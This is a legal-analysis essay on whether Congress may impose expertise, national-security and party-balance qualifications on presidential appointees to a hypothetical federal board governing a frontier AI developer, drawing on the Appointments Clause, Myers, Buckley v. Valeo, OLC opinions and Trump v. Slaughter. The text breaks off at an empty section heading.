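# Qualification and Party-Balance Rules for Presidential Appointees to a Federal AI Board

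## The power to create an office and the power to fill it

A qualification clause is a part of a statute that limits who may hold a public office, either by requiring something of the appointee or by excluding a group of people. Congress has written such clauses since the first years of the federal government. The head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must know emergency management, the Secretary of Defense must be a civilian, and many regulatory commissions must draw members from more than one political party. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 survey, *Statutory Qualifications for Executive Branch Positions*, most executive posts have no such clause, but boards and commissions commonly do.

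No federal board runs an AI company today. Suppose Congress placed a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) under a federal AI board whose members the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The board might decide whether to train a stronger model, who may use it, and when to withdraw it, and a President could fill the seats with loyal friends who knew nothing about these subjects. To prevent that, a drafter would probably consider three requirements: technical or safety expertise, national-security credentials, and a cap on the number of members from one party (a party limit). Whether Congress may impose them depends on an old division of labor, in which Congress creates the office and the President fills it.

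### How an appointment works

The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the Constitution, lays down how officers of the United States come into their posts. For a senior office there are four steps:

1. Congress establishes the office by law. For an AI board, this is the statute that creates the seats and fixes their powers, terms and pay.
2. The President nominates a person for each seat.
3. The Senate consents or refuses. It can turn down one nominee after another, but it cannot put forward its own.
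4. The President appoints the person whom the Senate has confirmed.

The Supreme Court has explained that dividing appointments between the President and the Senate checks both branches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026). The President's power to select nominees keeps Congress from taking over the executive branch, and the Senate's vote curbs abuse of that power and makes someone accountable for a bad appointment.

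The President cannot create a federal office alone. West argues in *Congressional Power over Office Creation* that the Constitution gives Congress exclusive authority to do so. Justice Clarence Thomas took the same view in a separate opinion in *Trump v. United States*, recalling the colonists' complaint that the King had created offices and sent "swarms of Officers" to fill them. An AI board therefore needs a statute, and Congress can attach conditions in it.

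The Appointments Clause does not mention qualifications, though the Constitution disqualifies a few people elsewhere. Under Article I, Section 6, a senator or representative may not take a civil office that Congress created during that member's current term, so the legislators who set up an AI board could not join it until those terms ended. The Constitution has no rule on expertise, credentials or party, so lawyers have had to infer one.

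Justia's *Appointments and Congressional Regulation of Offices* treats Congress's power to set qualifications as incidental to its power to establish the office, even though every qualification narrows the President's choice. The Heritage Foundation's *Appointments Clause* traces the practice to the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass the laws needed to carry out the government's powers. The argument against such qualifications starts from the word "nominate". If choosing the nominee is the President's job alone, a rule that excludes candidates takes away part of that job. President James Monroe made a similar argument in 1822, when he denied that Congress could restrain his free selection of "proper persons" for newly created offices.

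The Supreme Court has taken a position between the two. Congress may set reasonable and relevant qualifications, as long as they do not amount to what *Myers v. United States* (1926) called "legislative designation" of the officer. *All the President's Men*, a study of founding-era practice, argues that this standard lets Congress intrude too far and that many existing qualification statutes are invalid.

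### Whether board members would be officers

The Appointments Clause applies only to "Officers of the United States". In the case law that the Congressional Research Service summarizes, an officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law. Making rules, enforcing them and presiding over adversarial hearings can all count as significant authority. A principal officer has no superior except the President, while an inferior officer works under the direction of someone the President appointed with the Senate's consent.

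The working assumption is that members of the AI board would be principal officers exercising federal power, which is fairly safe for a board that issues binding orders and answers to no department. It would be wrong if Congress put the board under a cabinet secretary who could dismiss the members at will and block their decisions. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court classed the members of a federal health task force as inferior officers for those reasons.

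A board that only managed the company's business, by hiring staff, buying computing power and signing contracts, is a harder case. Courts have not settled whether contracting for the government counts as significant authority, although the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded in 2007 that it does. A federal board can also fall outside the clause. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that the members of the board overseeing Puerto Rico's finances were not officers of the United States because their duties were primarily local, even though the President appointed seven of the eight. A board in charge of a national AI company probably could not use that argument.

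If the members were inferior officers, Congress could authorize the President alone, a court or a department head to appoint them. If they were not officers at all, Congress could provide for some other method of selection.

### Why Congress cannot pick the members itself

In January 1976, the Supreme Court's *Buckley v. Valeo* struck down the system for appointing members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers campaign-finance law. Under that system, which Congress created in 1974, the President, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate each chose two of the six voting members, and both chambers had to confirm all six. Senator James Buckley, the former senator Eugene McCarthy and others sued. The ruling is relevant to any legislator who distrusts the President's choices and might prefer to have Congress select the experts instead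 of setting qualifications.

The Court reasoned that anyone "exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer, and that officers can be appointed only in the ways the Appointments Clause allows. The clause allows appointments by the President, the courts and the heads of departments, but not by the leaders of Congress. The Court also found support in the drafting history. An early draft of the Constitution let the Senate appoint ambassadors and Supreme Court justices, but the final text removed that power. Roger Sherman's motion to let ordinary laws provide for other ways of making appointments failed by nine states to one.

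Two arguments that failed in *Buckley* would almost certainly return in a debate over an AI board. Defenders of the FEC pointed out that Congress has unusually strong powers over elections, much as a sponsor might now say that frontier AI is unlike anything Congress has regulated before. The Court answered that no class of officer escapes the Appointments Clause "because of its special functions". The defenders also said that a President running for re-election should not choose the officials who oversee the election. The Court accepted that this fear was rational but held that it could not justify departing from the constitutional method of appointment. It described Congress's authority to create a commission as "broad indeed", but held that this authority did not allow Congress's own officers to fill the seats.

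The FEC kept the work that a congressional committee could have done, such as gathering information and investigating. It lost the power to make rules, issue advisory opinions, decide who could receive public funds and sue violators. The Court let the agency's past acts stand and delayed its judgment to give Congress time to amend the statute, but Congress missed the deadline. According to the Federal Election Commission's own account, *Buckley v. Valeo*, the agency's executive powers lapsed on March 23, 1976 and returned only on May 21, when the President reappointed the commissioners under an amended statute. Two months without enforcement was awkward for an election agency, but the same gap at a board in daily charge of an AI developer could leave nobody with lawful authority over the company's models.

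A bill that let the Speaker name two safety researchers to the AI board would be unconstitutional, and so would one that gave the House a vote on confirmation. Calling the board independent would not change that. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court stressed that the President appointed even the commissioners whom Congress had protected from dismissal, and the Court has since ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Congress could still choose the members of a panel that only studied the developer and reported back.

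That leaves Congress with indirect influence. *Congressional Power Under the Appointments Clause After Buckley v. Valeo* argues that the principles that forbid Congress to appoint officers directly also restrict indirect methods. A qualification clause is one of those methods, and how much it restricts the President depends a good deal on its form.

### Four forms of clause

| Form | Example for an AI board |
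|---|---|
| Requirement for every member | "Each member shall have at least five years of experience in building, testing or securing advanced AI systems." |
| Requirement for some seats | "At least two of the seven members shall have held a senior post in intelligence, defense or cybersecurity." |
| Disqualification | "No person may serve who worked for a frontier AI developer in the preceding three years." |
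| Advisory wording | "The President should seek nominees with a record of research on AI safety." |

The first three resemble provisions in existing law, many of which the Congressional Research Service has collected. The FEMA Administrator must have knowledge of the field and "not less than 5 years of executive leadership and management experience". On the federal board that sets accessibility standards, at least seven of the 25 members must be people with disabilities. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the big mortgage companies, may not have been an executive or director of a regulated company in the three years before appointment.

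A party limit is a little different because it disqualifies people only temporarily, depending on who already sits on the board. If the statute allows no more than four of seven members from the same party, then once four Republicans are sitting, every other Republican is ineligible until one of the four leaves.

Advisory wording, which lawyers call precatory, expresses a wish, so a President who ignores it breaks no law, though senators can quote it at a confirmation hearing. Mandatory wording can constrain the President almost as little. The President must choose the Archivist of the United States "solely on the basis of the professional qualifications required" for the job, but the statute leaves the President and the Senate to decide what those are. A drafter must therefore decide both whether to make a clause mandatory and how precisely to word it.

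### What OLC opinions and signing statements can do

A President who dislikes a mandatory clause has ways to treat it as advice. Lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) would say whether this is permissible. OLC also comments on the constitutionality of pending bills, according to the Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel*, so its lawyers would probably see an AI board bill before it reached the President's desk.

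The Office of Legal Counsel's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) describes OLC's legal advice as "controlling" for executive officials and adds that OLC may effectively have the last word on questions the courts are unlikely to resolve. The office gives its earlier opinions great weight but can reconsider and withdraw them. Its position on qualifications has changed over time. In 1979 it noted, without objecting, that Congress had required members of both parties on certain boards. In 1989 it declared that reserving a fixed number of commission seats for a party violated the Appointments Clause. By 1996 the Justice Department again acknowledged that Congress could set some qualifications, but it objected to a particular restriction on who could serve as U.S. Trade Representative.

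These OLC opinions do not bind courts. On April 1, 2026, OLC declared the whole Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, and two organizations sued five days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law* reported that in May a federal judge, John Bates, found the Act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House staff to obey it. The dispute has since reached the federal appeals court in Washington, where judges pressed the administration's lawyer hard, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The episode is only partly reassuring for supporters of a qualification clause, because Bates's order did not cover the President, who makes nominations.

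A signing statement is a President's written comment on a bill, issued when signing it. According to *The Legal Significance of Presidential Signing Statements* (1993), by the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a President can use one to give executive officials binding instructions on how to read the new law, or to announce that he considers a provision unconstitutional and will not carry it out. A President can also use one to try to influence how courts interpret the statute, a use for which OLC set out the arguments on both sides without choosing. A signing statement cannot delete a clause from the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Signing Statements* finds nothing unlawful in issuing a statement in itself, and focuses on the powers Presidents claim in it and what the executive branch then does.

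Presidents have used these statements to object to qualification clauses in particular, on grounds of presidential power. When George H. W. Bush signed a 1992 law creating a scholarship foundation, he objected to its requirements for trustees, including party affiliation, and said he would treat them as advisory. George W. Bush complained in 2006 that the new FEMA requirements ruled out many of the best-qualified people, and said he would read them consistently with the Appointments Clause. Bill Clinton objected in principle to the restriction on the Trade Representative but promised to follow it because he agreed with its aim.

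A court may take such an objection seriously. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington relied on a signing statement in which the President had denied legal force to a limit on his appointment power. But presidents and senators have usually settled these disputes politically rather than in court. The Congressional Research Service regarded it as an open question whether a statutory qualification legally binds either of them in the appointment process.

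## Check whether a requirement leaves the President a real choice

The usual test for a qualification clause comes from a lawsuit over a postmaster's pay. In July 1917 President Woodrow Wilson, with the Senate's consent, appointed Frank Myers postmaster of Portland, Oregon, for a four-year term. In January 1920 the administration demanded his resignation. Myers refused, and on February 2 the Postmaster General dismissed him on Wilson's instructions. Myers protested to Wilson and to a Senate committee, took no other work for the rest of his term, and sued for his lost salary of $8,838.71.

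An 1876 statute let the President remove a postmaster of Myers's rank only with the Senate's consent, which the Senate had never given. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against his estate in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, wrote for the majority that this part of the statute was unconstitutional because the President alone has the power to remove executive officers whom he has appointed with the Senate's consent.

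### The two passages on qualifications

Nobody in the case disputed that Myers had been eligible for his job. Qualifications came up because his side argued that if Congress had no power to regulate removals, it might also have no power to set qualifications for office, which it had often done. Taft replied that he saw no conflict between such rules and the President's powers, as long as the rules did not "so trench upon executive choice as to be in effect legislative designation", meaning that Congress has, in practice, picked the officer.

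A page later, Taft wrote that Congress may establish an office, settle its functions, fix its term and pay, and prescribe "reasonable and relevant qualifications and rules of eligibility", all subject to the Constitution's other provisions.

Between the two passages, Taft quoted James Madison's 1789 speech in the First Congress. Madison said that the legislature creates the office, defines its powers, limits its duration and attaches a salary, and that after that, legislators "ought to have nothing to do with designating the man to fill the office". Unlike Taft's list, Madison's does not include qualifications. *All the President's Men* argues that the speech contradicts the standard Taft used it to support. That seems a little strong, since a rule that the Attorney General must be a lawyer hardly designates a particular person. But the speech is poor evidence that Congress may set qualifications,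 and a challenger to an AI board statute would certainly quote it.

Both passages are dicta, meaning the Court did not need them to decide against Myers. A later court could therefore depart from them without overruling anything, and the Supreme Court has never had to apply them to a statute that a President defied. According to *All the President's Men*, they are the Court's only comment in support of legislative qualifications. In the 1980s the Court considered the unusual appointment rules for the Sentencing Commission and the Comptroller General but did not take up the conflict. Its 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* was again about removal.

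Old dicta still carry weight, however, when there is no better authority. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in 1986 that it was "entirely proper" for Congress to specify the qualifications for an office it had created. The federal appeals court in Washington said in 1998 that the Constitution limits the qualifications Congress can impose on presidential appointees, which implies that it can impose some. The Congressional Research Service was still using Taft's phrase "reasonable and relevant" in 2026. A lower court reviewing an AI board clause would very probably start from *Myers*.

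### Brandeis's catalogue

Three justices dissented in *Myers*, and none of them doubted that Congress could set qualifications. Justice James McReynolds said that Congress may prescribe them for a postmaster. Justice Louis Brandeis listed statutes restricting the President's nominations, and his list fills about ten pages of the published opinion, mostly in footnotes.

Some of the requirements Brandeis found are close to what a drafter would want for an AI board. In 1871 Congress required steam vessel inspectors to have knowledge, skill and practical experience in the uses of steam for navigation. That year it also required the fisheries commissioner to have proven "scientific and practical acquaintance with the fishes of the coast". A 1910 law required the director of the Bureau of Mines to have technical education and experience, and the original Federal Reserve Act of 1913 required two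 members of the Federal Reserve Board to be experienced in banking or finance. Brandeis also found rules on citizenship, residence, age, examinations and sobriety, as well as party requirements for the Civil Service Commission (1883), the Interstate Commerce Commission (1887) and the Federal Trade Commission (1914), among others.

Brandeis took the validity of these laws as common ground and used it to argue against Taft's theory of removal. He pointed out that no words in the Constitution authorize Congress to limit the President's choice of nominees, but Congress had done so since the beginning, every President had approved at least one such law, and every President had observed them. He argued that if the President's executive power could coexist with those limits, it could also coexist with a limit on removals. He concluded that such a long-established practice between Congress and the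 President should count almost as a judicial interpretation of the Constitution. Taft accepted the premise about qualifications but rejected the conclusion about removal.

The catalogue shows that Congress has restricted nominations in nearly every way a drafter could think of, which makes it hard to call an AI board clause a novelty. But it has three weaknesses as evidence today.

Brandeis said that the only question before the Court concerned inferior offices, and the early entries in his catalogue mostly deal with such posts. Members of an AI board, however, would probably be principal officers. *All the President's Men* reviewed the early statutes and found only one kind of qualification for principal officers before 1855, a requirement that certain legal officers, such as the Attorney General, be "learned in the law". Congress set no qualifications for the Secretaries of War, the Treasury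 and Foreign Affairs when it created those offices.

The catalogue also records what Congress enacted, whether or not it was lawful, including statutes that restricted offices by race, sex and land ownership. When discussing removal, Taft warned that the mere existence of a law means little if nobody has had occasion to contest it, and the same could be said of many qualifications.

Finally, presidents no longer observe such laws as consistently as Brandeis reported. A 1997 statute requires every federal appeals circuit, with one exception, to have at least one active judge from each state it covers. Its sponsors wanted a seat for Hawaii. According to *All the President's Men*, President Bill Clinton then nominated, and the Senate confirmed, eleven judges from other states to the circuit that includes Hawaii. The Senate was stricter in 1868, when it reconsidered its confirmation of a tax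 collector for the Montana Territory and sent the nomination back because the man did not live there. President Andrew Johnson appointed someone else.

### Three questions for a draft clause

Taft did not explain how to apply his two phrases, but a drafter can turn them into three questions and answer them for each requirement separately, then for the whole clause.

**Is the requirement relevant to the duties?** The answer depends on the powers the statute gives the board, so it makes sense to write those powers first. If the board decides whether a developer may train a stronger model, experience in testing AI systems is clearly relevant. If the board only approves budgets and contracts, requiring that experience of all seven members seems odd, though it would be sensible for perhaps two of them. Taft's word "reasonable" presumably also limits how demanding a requirement can be. For example,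 fifteen years of work on frontier language models would be relevant experience, but nobody has it because the technology is newer than that.

**How many people remain eligible?** The extreme case is a 1916 law that created a post of Judge Advocate, a military lawyer. The appointee had to be a civilian between 45 and 50 who had been an army captain for two years, had sat for ten years on the Supreme Court of the Philippine Islands, and knew Spanish and Spanish law. Although few of these conditions would have looked outrageous alone, only one man in the country, Judge Adam Carson, met them all, and he got the job.

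The same thing could happen to an AI board by accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 Americans have five years of experience in building or testing advanced AI. If one in twenty of them has also held a senior post in national security, 1,000 remain. If four in five of those have recently worked for a frontier AI developer and a conflict-of-interest rule excludes them, 200 remain. A party limit that excludes 40 percent of that group at the time leaves 120, some of whom may not accept a government salary. Choosing among 120 people is still some way from legislative designation, but another requirement or two would bring it uncomfortably close. Spreading the requirements over different seats avoids most of the problem, since a seat for an AI engineer and another for a former intelligence official each draw on a large group.

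The Court has never set a minimum number of eligible candidates that a requirement must leave. The count should include only people who are eligible when a vacancy arises, since a requirement that leaves plenty of candidates one year could leave few after most of them have gone to work for AI developers.

Whether Congress controls who qualifies is a separate question from how many candidates the President has. A list of fifty names from the Speaker of the House would give the President more candidates than some technical requirements do, but an officer of Congress would have chosen all of them. *All the President's Men* describes the Comptroller General's post as one the President must fill from three names supplied by leaders of Congress. A 1920 statute in Brandeis's catalogue required the President to appoint three members of the Railroad Labor Board from six nominees offered by railway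 employees, and three more from six offered by the companies. Justia's annotations describe the examples of such lists as ambiguous support for the practice, so a drafter should probably not rely on them for a board with executive power.

A qualification can restrict the President's choice less obviously than a list of candidates does. If members need a certificate from an AI safety institute, whoever runs the institute decides who is eligible, and if congressional leaders choose the institute's director, Congress comes close to choosing the board. A safer statute would describe the knowledge a member must have and let the President and the Senate judge whether a nominee has it.

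Four possible requirements come out quite differently:

| Draft requirement | Relevance to the duties | People left to choose from | Who decides who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years of experience in building, testing or securing advanced AI | Strong, if the board rules on training and release | Probably thousands | The President, then the Senate |
| Service as head of a particular federal AI testing office | Strong | A handful | Whoever appointed the earlier heads |
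| A place on a list of ten names that the Speaker compiles | Depends on the names | Ten | A leader of Congress |
| No more than four of seven members from one party | Disputed | Tens of millions | The President, within the limit |

Under the *Myers* standard, the experience requirement would probably survive, but the testing office and Speaker's list requirements probably would not. The party limit is easy to defend on the number of candidates it leaves eligible. Its relevance is harder to defend, because a person's party has no obvious connection with the ability to judge an AI system. Defenders have to argue that party balance is relevant to the board's work as a group.

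### Kennedy's argument against any statutory limit

This analysis assumes that *Myers* sets the right standard. The most important judicial challenge to that assumption is Justice Anthony Kennedy's concurrence in *Public Citizen v. United States Department of Justice* (1989).

Since 1952 the Justice Department had asked a committee of the American Bar Association, a private lawyers' group, to rate potential judicial nominees in confidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, sued for their names and the committee's reports under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires groups that advise the government to open their meetings and records. Five justices read the Act as not covering the committee and so avoided the constitutional question. Kennedy, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the Act plainly covered the committee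 and was therefore unconstitutional as applied to judicial nominations.

Kennedy began with the text of the Appointments Clause, which gives Congress as a whole no part in choosing the nominee. He then divided the Court's earlier cases into two lines. The Court had sometimes weighed an intrusion on a presidential power against Congress's reasons for it when the power was only implied, as with removal. It had tolerated no intrusion when the Constitution expressly gave the power to the President, as with pardons, because the Constitution had already settled the balance. He wrote that judges could not lower the minimum age for a President from 35 to 30, however sensible 30 might be. Because nomination is an express power, he concluded, courts may not weigh Congress's reasons, and even a law that interferes with how the President gathers advice about candidates is void.

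If Congress may not regulate the advice, it is hard to see how it could exclude candidates altogether. Kennedy said the only limit on the President's power to nominate principal officers was the constitutional ban on appointing sitting legislators to certain offices. Taken literally, this would invalidate every qualification Congress sets for a principal officer, including the 1789 rule that the Attorney General be learned in the law. Courts would also not consider Congress's reasons for requiring expertise on an AI board, however dangerous the technology.

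There are good reasons not to read Kennedy's opinion quite so literally. He was discussing a disclosure law and did not mention statutory qualifications or Taft's passages about them. A supporter of qualifications can reply that that law interfered with the President's deliberations, whereas a qualification is part of the description of an office that Congress did not have to create. Only three of the eight participating justices signed the opinion, so it is not binding.

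Still, a drafter should take Kennedy's view seriously, because it fits the Court's recent tendency to read the President's powers broadly. *Myers* gave stronger protection to the removal power, which the Constitution does not mention, than to the appointment power, which it does. A court could resolve this mismatch by adopting Kennedy's view, and then only advisory wording would survive for principal officers. A drafter can prepare for this by writing the statute so that the board can still function if a court strikes down every mandatory requirement.

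### The Justice Department's changing position

The executive branch's lawyers have held more than one of these views. In 1979 OLC looked to the nature of the office. Under that approach, a rule could be proper for a multi-member commission but improper for a close presidential adviser. This is quite favorable for an AI board, and a drafter can use it by stating in the statute why the board's work calls for each qualification.

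In 1989, the year of Kennedy's opinion, OLC took a much harder line. It objected not only to party seats but also to other qualifications for principal officers, arguing that the Senate's consent is the only check the Constitution places on the President's choice. Under this view, the President could treat the AI board's qualification clause as advice and nominate anyone he liked. A lawsuit might follow, but the nominee could already be running the board by then.

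The Justice Department had partly retreated from its earlier position by 1996, when OLC issued a general opinion titled *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress*. That position was not final. OLC explained in an attached note that it would advise on separation-of-powers questions as they arose and would not draft a superseding memorandum without a specific context.

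The Justice Department's lawyers have precedents both for accepting a qualification clause and for ignoring it, and their choice would probably depend on the President they served. A drafter should plan for the 1989 position, because it could leave the clause without effect from the first day. Senators can ask the administration for its view while the bill is in committee and they can still bargain over the wording. They can also decide in advance to reject ineligible nominees, which OLC cannot prevent.

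### How much scholars would allow

Legal scholars are as divided as the government. At one extreme, some argue that the power to create an office includes the power to decide who may hold it. In 1871, Attorney General Amos Akerman inferred Congress's right to prescribe qualifications from its power to create offices. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes used similar reasoning about removal in his *Myers* dissent, where he called the postmaster's job an office "that Congress may abolish tomorrow". On this view, if Congress can refuse to create an AI board at all, it can also require the board's members to be experts.

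West gives the fullest modern version of this view. He argues that Congress has the democratic and technical capacity to organize the government, and that its exclusive power over offices extends to qualification clauses. According to *All the President's Men*, he would uphold even a qualification so narrow that it amounts to legislative designation. This goes too far. Congress could have abolished the Federal Election Commission, but *Buckley v. Valeo* did not allow congressional leaders to appoint its commissioners. *Buckley* would mean very little if Congress could achieve the same result by describing its preferred candidate in enough detail. West's view would leave a drafter with no constitutional concerns about qualifications, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

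At the other end of the debate, Hanah Metchis Volokh reads the Appointments Clause as two clauses, one for officers whom the Senate must confirm and one for inferior officers appointed without Senate confirmation. *The Two Appointments Clauses* (Volokh 2008) appeared after a lawsuit over the qualifications of the deputy director of the Patent and Trademark Office.

In her blog post *Advice, Consent, and Statutory Qualifications*, Volokh argues that because the federal government has only the powers the Constitution grants it, one must ask whether anything gives Congress the power to set qualifications before asking whether anything forbids it. The *Myers* test omits the first question. Volokh concludes that Congress can set qualifications only for inferior officers. She gives little weight to the statutes of the early republic because, in her view, nobody at the time defended them on principle.

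Nachmany (2020), in *The Senate vs. the Law*, sides with Volokh and stresses the role of the House of Representatives. A qualification can become law only if the House passes it, which gives the House a say over who may hold office, even though the Constitution reserves that choice to the President and the Senate. Nachmany looks to the confirmation process as the way to challenge such laws. If the President nominates someone who lacks a statutory qualification and the Senate confirms that person anyway, they have in effect overridden the House. For an AI board this is perhaps the most realistic danger, because a President and a Senate majority who agree can do it without a court or a new doctrine.

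Other writers have made the same kind of argument against party limits. Adam Rappaport argued in 2001 that the party rule for the Court of International Trade was unconstitutional under any theory of the separation of powers. In *Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism* (2015), Ronald Krotoszynski, Johnjerica Hodge and Wesley Wintermyer found such limits at independent agencies open to serious doubt because the Supreme Court had begun to read the separation of powers strictly. These arguments are a reason to put the party limit in its own subsection, so that the expertise requirements can stand if a court strikes down the limit.

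*All the President's Men* argues for a compromise in which Congress may require only the minimum capacities a person needs to do the job. It finds a total ban on qualifications hard to square with the First Congress, which included several of the Constitution's framers and still required the Attorney General to be a trained lawyer. But it also argues that the framers deliberately kept selection away from the full legislature. They rejected proposals to let Congress appoint officers, partly because they thought a large body would choose for political reasons, and relied on the President's reputation and the Senate's veto to keep out incompetent appointees.

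This view changes the second of the three questions above, because the number of remaining candidates doesn't affect whether Congress is acting within its powers. A party limit would fail even if it left tens of millions of candidates, because members of either party can do the work. A demanding technical rule could pass even if few people met it, as long as nobody else could perform the duties.

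The compromise is attractive but hard to apply, because people will disagree about what a member of an AI board minimally needs. Some might require five years in an AI laboratory, and others only the ability to follow a technical briefing and ask good questions. The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks, since Congress may have rarely set qualifications for principal officers before 1855 because it saw no need for them. Even so, the minimum-capacity test is probably the best one for drafters to use. A requirement that passes it would also count as reasonable and relevant under *Myers*, and would be invalid only under the strictest readings, including Kennedy's and Volokh's.

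Volokh's reading has one exception. Her objection would not apply if Congress made the members inferior officers, by putting the board under a cabinet secretary, and let the President alone or the secretary appoint them. This would give Congress a firmer qualification clause, but the Senate would lose its vote on the members and the secretary could overrule the experts.

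## Check the requirement against Trump v. Slaughter

A drafter who wants the board's members to be principal officers also has to consider *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026. The case was about dismissing commissioners, and the Court did not rule on whom a President may appoint. But its reasoning depends heavily on the President's need for subordinates he can trust, and opponents of any qualification clause will quote that reasoning.

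### The dismissals and the ruling

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, has five seats. Under its 1914 statute, no more than three commissioners may belong to one party, and the President may remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, joined in 2018 after President Trump nominated her and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. In March 2025, when the commission had two members from each party, Trump fired her and the other Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the statutory grounds and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Both sued, though Bedoya later resigned and the courts dismissed his claims.

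Slaughter won in the district court because of a precedent about her own agency, the FTC. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, who died soon afterwards. Humphrey's executor sued for the unpaid salary, and in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power" because its work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Congress later created dozens of commissions whose members had similar protection from removal.

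The Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and held that FTC commissioners' protection from at-will removal is unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution places executive power in one President, that officers who exercise it act on his behalf, and that he can answer for them only if he can dismiss them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, and Roberts called each of these powers executive. The President could therefore fire members of an AI board with similar powers at any time for any reason.

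The Court did not rule on the FTC's party limit. It had agreed to decide only whether the removal protection was valid, and Roberts mentioned party balance in passing. The law firm Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* concluded that the ruling does not itself end the similar limit at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because dismissal and appointment are separate questions. It added that some people still think such limits are vulnerable.

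### What opponents of a clause can quote

Roberts quoted Representative Fisher Ames, who told the First Congress in 1789 that a President responsible to his country must have "a choice in selecting his assistants", control over them, and the power to remove them. Ames grouped the choice of assistants with the removal power, which the Court has just declared Congress cannot restrict. Roberts also quoted James Madison, who listed appointing, overseeing and controlling officers together as executive by nature.

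Both men, however, were arguing about removal, not about a statute on qualifications. Ames also said that the President should be able to remove assistants when he finds that the "qualifications which induced their appointment" no longer exist, so a challenger can reply that Ames expected the President to judge qualifications himself. Still, the same Congress required the Attorney General to be trained in law, so its members evidently thought that the law could set some limits on the President's choice of assistants.

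Opponents of a party limit are most likely to quote the end of the majority opinion, where Roberts wrote that the Senate decides whether to confirm the people a President prefers, but that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". Under a party limit, the President still nominates every member and can now dismiss any who disappoint him. He also doesn't have to appoint anyone from the other party. If the limit is four of seven members, he could appoint four allies and leave three seats empty, unless the statute requires more than four members for a quorum. The SEC, for example, had three Republicans and no Democrats when Cooley wrote.

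Another part of the opinion probably threatens qualification requirements more. Slaughter's lawyers proposed that courts uphold limits on removal that Congress had reasonable grounds to adopt. Roberts dismissed this as "neither limiting nor much of a principle" and grouped removal with pardons and vetoes, which Congress cannot restrict. Yet under the *Myers* standard for qualifications, judges decide whether a requirement is reasonable and relevant, which is the same kind of inquiry. In his 1989 concurrence, Justice Kennedy accepted such weighing for limits on removal but not on nomination. Now that the Court refuses to weigh even limits on removal, it is harder to justify weighing limits on nomination.

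Defenders can answer with *Myers*, which Roberts called a landmark and followed closely. Taft accepted rules on eligibility in that opinion, and *Slaughter* did not discuss or withdraw those passages.

The majority was also not persuaded by long practice. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in dissent that Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887. Roberts replied that the Court struck down congressional vetoes of executive actions in 1983 even though Congress had adopted nearly 300 provisions for them. He gave much more weight to what the first Congresses did. This matters for a drafter because the requirements differ in age. A drafter can argue that an expertise requirement descends from the 1789 rule on the Attorney General, while the party limits in Justice Brandeis's catalogue begin in the 1880s.

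### What defenders can quote

Roberts's acknowledgment of the Senate's role leaves a Senate majority free to reject every nominee who lacks the experience it wants. The acknowledgment gives less support to a statutory requirement, in which the House also has a say.

The dissent is more useful to a defender of an AI board clause. Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, observed that agencies like the FTC exist only because Congress created them, and that the President can fill only offices "established by Law", and only with the Senate's consent. She was arguing against the majority's view of removal. If the President's power to appoint is limited, she reasoned, the Constitution is unlikely to have given him an unlimited power to dismiss without mentioning it. A defender of the clause can accept that she lost on removal and still use her premise about appointment,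 which the majority did not dispute. But a premise from three dissenting justices will not win a case on its own, and creating an office is different from limiting who may hold it.

Both sides can use a footnote on severability, which means cutting an invalid provision from a statute and keeping the rest. Roberts recalled that in earlier cases the Court had struck the invalid protection against firing and left the rest of the statute intact. Under that approach, the FTC keeps its party limit for now. If a court struck down an AI board's expertise requirement, the board would probably keep all its powers without it. In one of those earlier cases, the Court asked whether Congress would have preferred no agency to one whose members the President can fire. Legislators who would rather have no AI board than an unqualified one should say so in the statute, because otherwise a court will have to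 guess.

In his concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch suspected that Congress would have given the agencies less power had it known that Presidents would control them. That power is difficult to take back because a President can veto the attempt. It is therefore prudent to give an AI board only the powers that Congress would entrust to members the President chose freely.

Gorsuch also doubted that neutral experts had ever run these agencies. Humphrey, whose name stood for expert independence for ninety years, was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race. According to Gorsuch, Humphrey seems to have owed his post mainly to his loyalty to the Republican Party, and perhaps to his ties with lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. The FTC's party limit did not prevent such an appointment, so if Congress wants AI expertise on the board, it has to require it separately.

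### From removal to appointment

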